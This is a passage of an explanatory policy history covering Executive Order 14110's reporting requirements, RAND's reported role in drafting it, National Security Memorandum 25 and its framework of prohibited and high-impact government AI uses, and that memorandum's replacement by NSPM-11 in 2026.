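Cruz wrote in his letter that RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the government, had an "outsized role" in drafting the order, particularly section 4. He cited Politico's reporting that RAND staff had given the White House substantial written drafts. He added that the order contained all six policy recommendations that a RAND official, Jeff Alstott, had made to a Senate subcommittee in September 2023, about six weeks before the signing. A RAND spokesperson described the contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions.

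Cruz also pointed to money and personal ties. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, led White House policy on technology and national security at the NSC and OSTP before taking over at RAND in July 2022, according to *Jason Matheny Biography* (2023). At the NSC, he worked in Sullivan's organisation. He was also a trustee of the body that oversees Anthropic, one of the companies the rules were likely to cover. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation* (2023) records a $10.5 million gift in October 2023, the month of the order, for Matheny to spend at his discretion. The foundation's main funder, Dustin Moskovitz, had been an early investor in Anthropic.

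The connections also extend to White House staff. Matheny had hired Buchanan from a Georgetown centre that Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". The newspaper cautioned that such ties do not prove donors dictated anyone's views, since donors often support people who already agree with them.

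The reported drafts are better evidence of influence than the grants. But officials often ask outside experts for text, and the White House could have drawn much of section 4.2 from the commitments it had negotiated that summer. The reporting duty would fall first on established AI companies, because few others could afford to cross the thresholds, although Cruz thought the order protected those companies. None of this evidence shows that Sullivan requested or read RAND's drafts.

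### How much reporting took place

On January 26, 2024, two days before its deadline, Commerce sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. That day, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said companies would have to tell the department "every time they train a new large language model" and share the safety results. The White House announced on January 29 that developers of the most powerful systems now had to report this information and any large computing clusters.

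Stanford HAI was more cautious and marked the task as still in progress. Commerce had not disclosed which companies it was surveying, and the order called for continuing reports. In September 2024 Commerce confirmed that it had collected information through the survey but did not say what it had learned. The Act required it to keep the companies' answers confidential.

The September proposal would have required companies to notify Commerce each quarter of any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those planned for the next six months, and then to answer its questions within 30 days. The proposal kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but moved biological models to a separate survey. It also raised the connection speed that defined a cluster and dropped the condition that all the machines be in one data centre. Commerce expected the new respondents to spend a combined total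 of about 5,000 hours a year on the reporting, a small burden for companies of that size.

*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, still listed the rule as a proposal in mid-November, two months before President Trump revoked the order. The January 2024 survey is therefore the only confirmed round of reporting. Supporters had hoped for more. The Federation of American Scientists' *An Early Warning System for AI-Powered Threats to National Security* counted the order's reporting requirements among the existing parts of a system that could alert officials to dangerous new abilities before anyone misused them.

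## What became of the memorandum that the order required?

Sullivan and Reed had to give Biden a proposed memorandum by July 26, 2024, and they appear to have met the deadline. A White House spokesperson confirmed that day that the memorandum had gone to the president, according to FedScoop's *Apple agrees to White House AI commitments*. The government technology news site MeriTalk also reported that the NSC had delivered it in line with the order. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024) for the nine-month mark said that agencies had finished every 270-day task on schedule. All of this evidence comes from the White House itself. Sullivan and Prabhakar also briefed Biden on AI on July 26. The White House (2024) summary of that meeting lists national security among the topics but does not mention the proposed memorandum.

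Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) on October 24, 360 days after the order. The order set a deadline for the proposal but not for his signature, so the three months between that deadline and the signing don't show that anyone was late.

### How officials wrote it

The day before publication, two senior officials briefed reporters on condition of anonymity. According to the White House transcript, one of them said the policy process had run "over the last year or so", which would mean that work began soon after Biden signed the order. A group of lawyers worked alongside the policy staff, checking compliance with existing law and dealing with new legal questions.

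Sullivan announced the memorandum the next day at the National Defense University in Washington. He thanked colleagues from the intelligence agencies, the Defense Department and the NSC staff for the "blood, sweat, toil, and tears" they had put into it. According to CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained*, officials had drawn inspiration from early Cold War strategy papers, including NSC-68, which in 1950 recommended a massive military build-up in response to the Soviet nuclear programme. That ambition helps explain why the memorandum, which was required to cover two subjects, grew to nearly 40 pages.

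Twelve advocacy groups and three individual experts also tried to influence the draft. In July 2024 they addressed a letter to Sullivan and Reed, published by the Brennan Center (2024), a law and policy institute. They wanted the memorandum to follow the budget office's rules for civilian agencies as closely as possible. They also asked for outside oversight, and for bans or heavy restrictions on uses such as mass surveillance, emotion recognition and the selection of targets for attack.

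### Sullivan's case for moving faster

At the university, Sullivan spoke to rising military and intelligence professionals, who would have to carry out the policy. He told them that American companies led the world in AI but that the government was not using this advantage quickly enough. He warned that a rival with weaker models could still gain an advantage by deploying them sooner, and compared this to having the best team but losing because it never took the field. He wanted agencies to start using the most advanced systems just after companies developed them, as many private firms did.

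He then argued that safeguards would help, because officials who doubt that a system is safe or reliable will be slower to try it. "Uncertainty breeds caution," he said, and he supported this with the railway comparison that Buchanan also used. CSIS added that government staff worry about breaking rules they have never heard of, and that a clear list of what they may and may not do reduces that risk to their careers.

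The argument is stronger for some safeguards than for others. A list of banned uses can settle a doubt in minutes, but an independent evaluation before deployment takes time, however clear the requirement is. That delay is worthwhile only if the evaluation catches problems that would have caused more trouble later. Sullivan gave no example of a safeguard that had sped up work at the defence or intelligence agencies.

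### Rules for the government's own AI

Section 4.8 required the memorandum to cover two subjects, the first of which was the government's use of AI. In the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Biden told the defence and intelligence agencies to hire more AI specialists, share models and computing power, and revise policies that hindered responsible use. The Defense Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had 30 days to set up a working group on buying AI. Within 210 days, the group had to recommend changes to purchasing rules, including simpler procedures for companies without experienced contracting teams.

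Most of the restrictions are in a companion document published the same day, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). Because it was separate, a committee of deputies from the departments could update it without a new presidential memorandum. It applied to every kind of AI used in national security systems, while the memorandum dealt mainly with frontier models.

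Under the framework, agencies could not use AI with the intent or purpose to:

- profile, target or track people solely because they had exercised their legal rights, such as free speech;
- unlawfully suppress speech or access to a lawyer, or unlawfully disadvantage people because of traits such as race, sex or religion;
- detect someone's emotions without a lawful and justified reason, or infer traits such as religion or political identity from biometric data alone;
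- estimate the civilian casualties of an attack without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff;
- make the final decision on a person's immigration status;
- issue intelligence reports based solely on AI output without warning the reader;
- remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

A second category, high-impact uses, remained legal but required precautions. A use was high-impact if the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision that could create or worsen significant risks to security, rights or safety. The framework's examples include identifying people in real time from biometric data alone for military or police action, labelling someone a suspected terrorist, and running malicious software that rewrites its own code without human oversight.

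Before using such a system, an agency had to write down its purpose, expected benefits and possible failures, and check the quality of its data. It had to test the system in realistic conditions, train the operators and make particular people accountable for the decisions. Where feasible, officials who had not helped develop the system would also evaluate it. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, the agency was not supposed to use it.

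Agencies had 180 days to start following these practices. Their chief AI officers could waive a practice if, for example, it would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officers could not delegate this power and had to tell the national security adviser about each waiver within three days, according to CSIS.

The framework also partly settled when foreigners would get protection, which section 4.8 had left open. Some high-impact categories, such as labelling suspected terrorists, applied to anyone. But a longer list borrowed from the civilian rules applied only to activities that took place in the United States, affected Americans or concerned entry to the country. The framework left autonomous weapons to an existing Pentagon policy, Directive 3000.09.

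### Foreign threats

The order also required the memorandum to address adversaries' use of AI. Biden put most of this material in a classified annex, so outsiders cannot judge how well the memorandum met this requirement.

The public text has more on a related problem, the theft of American AI. The text includes model weights among the "critical technical artifacts", information that would make it much cheaper for someone else to recreate or use a model. The intelligence director's office had 180 days to identify the most vulnerable points in the AI supply chain and list the most likely ways a foreign state could disrupt or compromise them. The committee that reviews foreign investments had to consider whether a deal would give a foreign buyer access to training techniques or other secrets.

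Sullivan told his audience that the memorandum made threats to the AI industry a "top-tier intelligence priority", which would bring more money and staff. The public text required only that the NSC staff and the intelligence director's office review the country's intelligence priorities and recommend changes within 90 days, though the classified annex may have gone further.

### What went beyond the mandate

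The memorandum contains a detailed policy on testing commercial models, which Section 4.8 did not require from Sullivan and Reed. It made the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, the government's main point of contact for companies willing to have their frontier models tested. Within 180 days, the institute was to try to test at least two models before their release. It would check whether the models could help with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons, act maliciously on their own, or automate the development of other models that could do these things.

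The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, would develop classified tests for cyber threats, and the Energy Department would do the same for nuclear and radiological ones. The institute would report its findings to the president through the national security adviser at least once a year.

An official on the press call described the memorandum as the institute's "formal charter". Testing before release had already begun under the institute's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024) for the order's first anniversary. The memorandum gave the institute a clearer place in the government but no power to make companies take part. When a reporter asked whether the administration wanted to make the companies' promises binding, an official replied that the memorandum was mainly about the government's own commitments and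 that Congress was considering several bills.

Biden also treated the supply of chips, electricity and skilled workers as a matter of national security. Agencies were to help foreign AI experts enter the country, and the White House chief of staff's office would coordinate faster permits for data centres, clean power plants and transmission lines. Sullivan warned that the country might need "tens or even hundreds of gigawatts" of new clean power within a few years. CSIS put total US generating capacity at 1,250 gigawatts, and noted that Congress and state and local governments held much of the authority over funding and permits. Divyansh Kaushik, a technology policy specialist at a consulting firm, said the memorandum took "a very, very broad view of national security", according to FedScoop's *AI national security memo aims to avoid U.S. ‘squandering’ its lead*.

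### Who would check the agencies?

Civil-liberties groups objected most strongly to the lack of outside oversight. An Associated Press report carried by Newsday quoted Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union as saying that national security agencies would be left to "police themselves". These agencies had to keep inventories of their high-impact AI but, unlike civilian agencies, did not have to publish them.

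Experts responding in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, made more specific criticisms. Ashley Deeks, a former legal adviser to the NSC, noted that agencies had to send several reports to the president or the national security adviser but none to Congress. Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center thought most of the prohibitions were very narrow. For example, the ban on targeting people "based solely" on their use of constitutional rights would rarely stop an agency, because the agency could usually point to another reason.

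Both also credited the administration with taking on the subject. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, the former Biden official who had warned about police and border agencies in 2023, said the documents went "a lot further" in protecting people than they had to. The July letter-writers got some of what they wanted, including limits on emotion recognition and safeguards resembling the civilian ones, but not a ban on using AI to select targets.

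Officials had answered some of these concerns in advance on the press call. They said that agencies already had to approve any national security system before using it, that early projects would be experiments, and that they would keep updating the framework. When asked whether the United States would consider banning lethal autonomous weapons, they did not say yes or no, but cited Directive 3000.09 and a declaration on responsible military AI that about 60 countries had joined. Their replies all concerned controls inside the executive branch, so none addressed the complaint about outside oversight.

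### Revocation and replacement

Biden left office 88 days after signing the memorandum. Only two of the dated tasks in the public text were due by then, and both were to set up interagency groups. The review of intelligence priorities was due two days after he left, and agencies had until April 2025 to adopt the safeguards for high-impact uses. Sullivan's successors would therefore receive nearly all the reports that the memorandum routed through his office.

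President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. FedScoop reported that he later directed agencies to revise or rescind work stemming from it. The memorandum, a separate directive, survived. A speaker on a 2025 Just Security podcast, *Trump's AI Strategy Takes Shape*, described it as "still in place", though that doesn't establish how many of its tasks agencies carried out.

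Trump replaced it on June 5, 2026, with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also rescinded NSM-25's "associated guidance". The two differ most on suppliers and on limits:

| | NSM-25 (2024) | NSPM-11 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Faster use of frontier models, with safeguards for high-impact uses | Faster use of frontier models, with fewer "unnecessary barriers" |
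| Testing | AI Safety Institute leads voluntary tests of commercial models; agencies test the systems they use | Defence and intelligence agencies write standard test methods and help plan a test range |
| Suppliers | Simpler purchasing and more competition | Several suppliers, none able to disable or materially change a system without government approval |
| Limits on use | Published lists of prohibited and high-impact uses | No censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance; new governance policy due in 90 days |

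The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called NSM-25 outdated and said it had burdened adoption with "ideological mandates". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on emerging technology, saw more continuity than change in the policy. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, written with Nguyen, he pointed out that both presidents held human commanders responsible for how their forces used AI.

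Sullivan's speech supports Horowitz on adoption, since its main message was that agencies had to move faster. Both memoranda also offered companies government help against theft. NSPM-11 mentions malicious distillation, in which someone trains a rival model on the outputs of a better one.

The change in testing is harder to judge. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, contrasted Biden's voluntary tests at a civilian agency with Trump's decision to bring testing in-house. But NSM-25 had already left agencies to do their own evaluations of the systems they planned to use. The AI Safety Institute's job was to find out whether commercial models were dangerous, which NSPM-11 largely does not address.

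The supplier rules came after a dispute with Anthropic. The Pentagon wanted to use the company's model for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred its use in lethal autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, as Nguyen and Horowitz recount. NSPM-11 requires agencies, to the extent the law permits, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, but an agency head can grant an exception for up to a year. Breaking Defense noted that such an exception could cover Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model already in use at the NSA.

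The limits on use changed the most. NSPM-11's ban on unlawful surveillance mainly repeats existing law, as did some of NSM-25's prohibitions. But the earlier framework also restricted practices that might otherwise be legal, such as reading people's emotions or relying on poorly tested casualty estimates. NSPM-11 has no comparable public list. Its public text also omits the rule on keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, although Trump ordered a classified annex and a new governance policy that could include one. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), EPIC, a privacy group that had signed the 2024 letter to Sullivan and Reed, accused the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights.

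Trump dealt with commercial models in an executive order signed three days before NSPM-11. The order authorised the NSA to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models" and created a voluntary process for developers to submit them for review before release, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. The review was meant to leave time to fix any flaws it found.

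Sullivan, who now teaches at Harvard, repeated his 2024 argument that guardrails could ultimately help speed innovation at a forum there on October 5, 2026. He also warned that the United States and China might each be so intent on winning that neither would take the necessary safety measures, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026).
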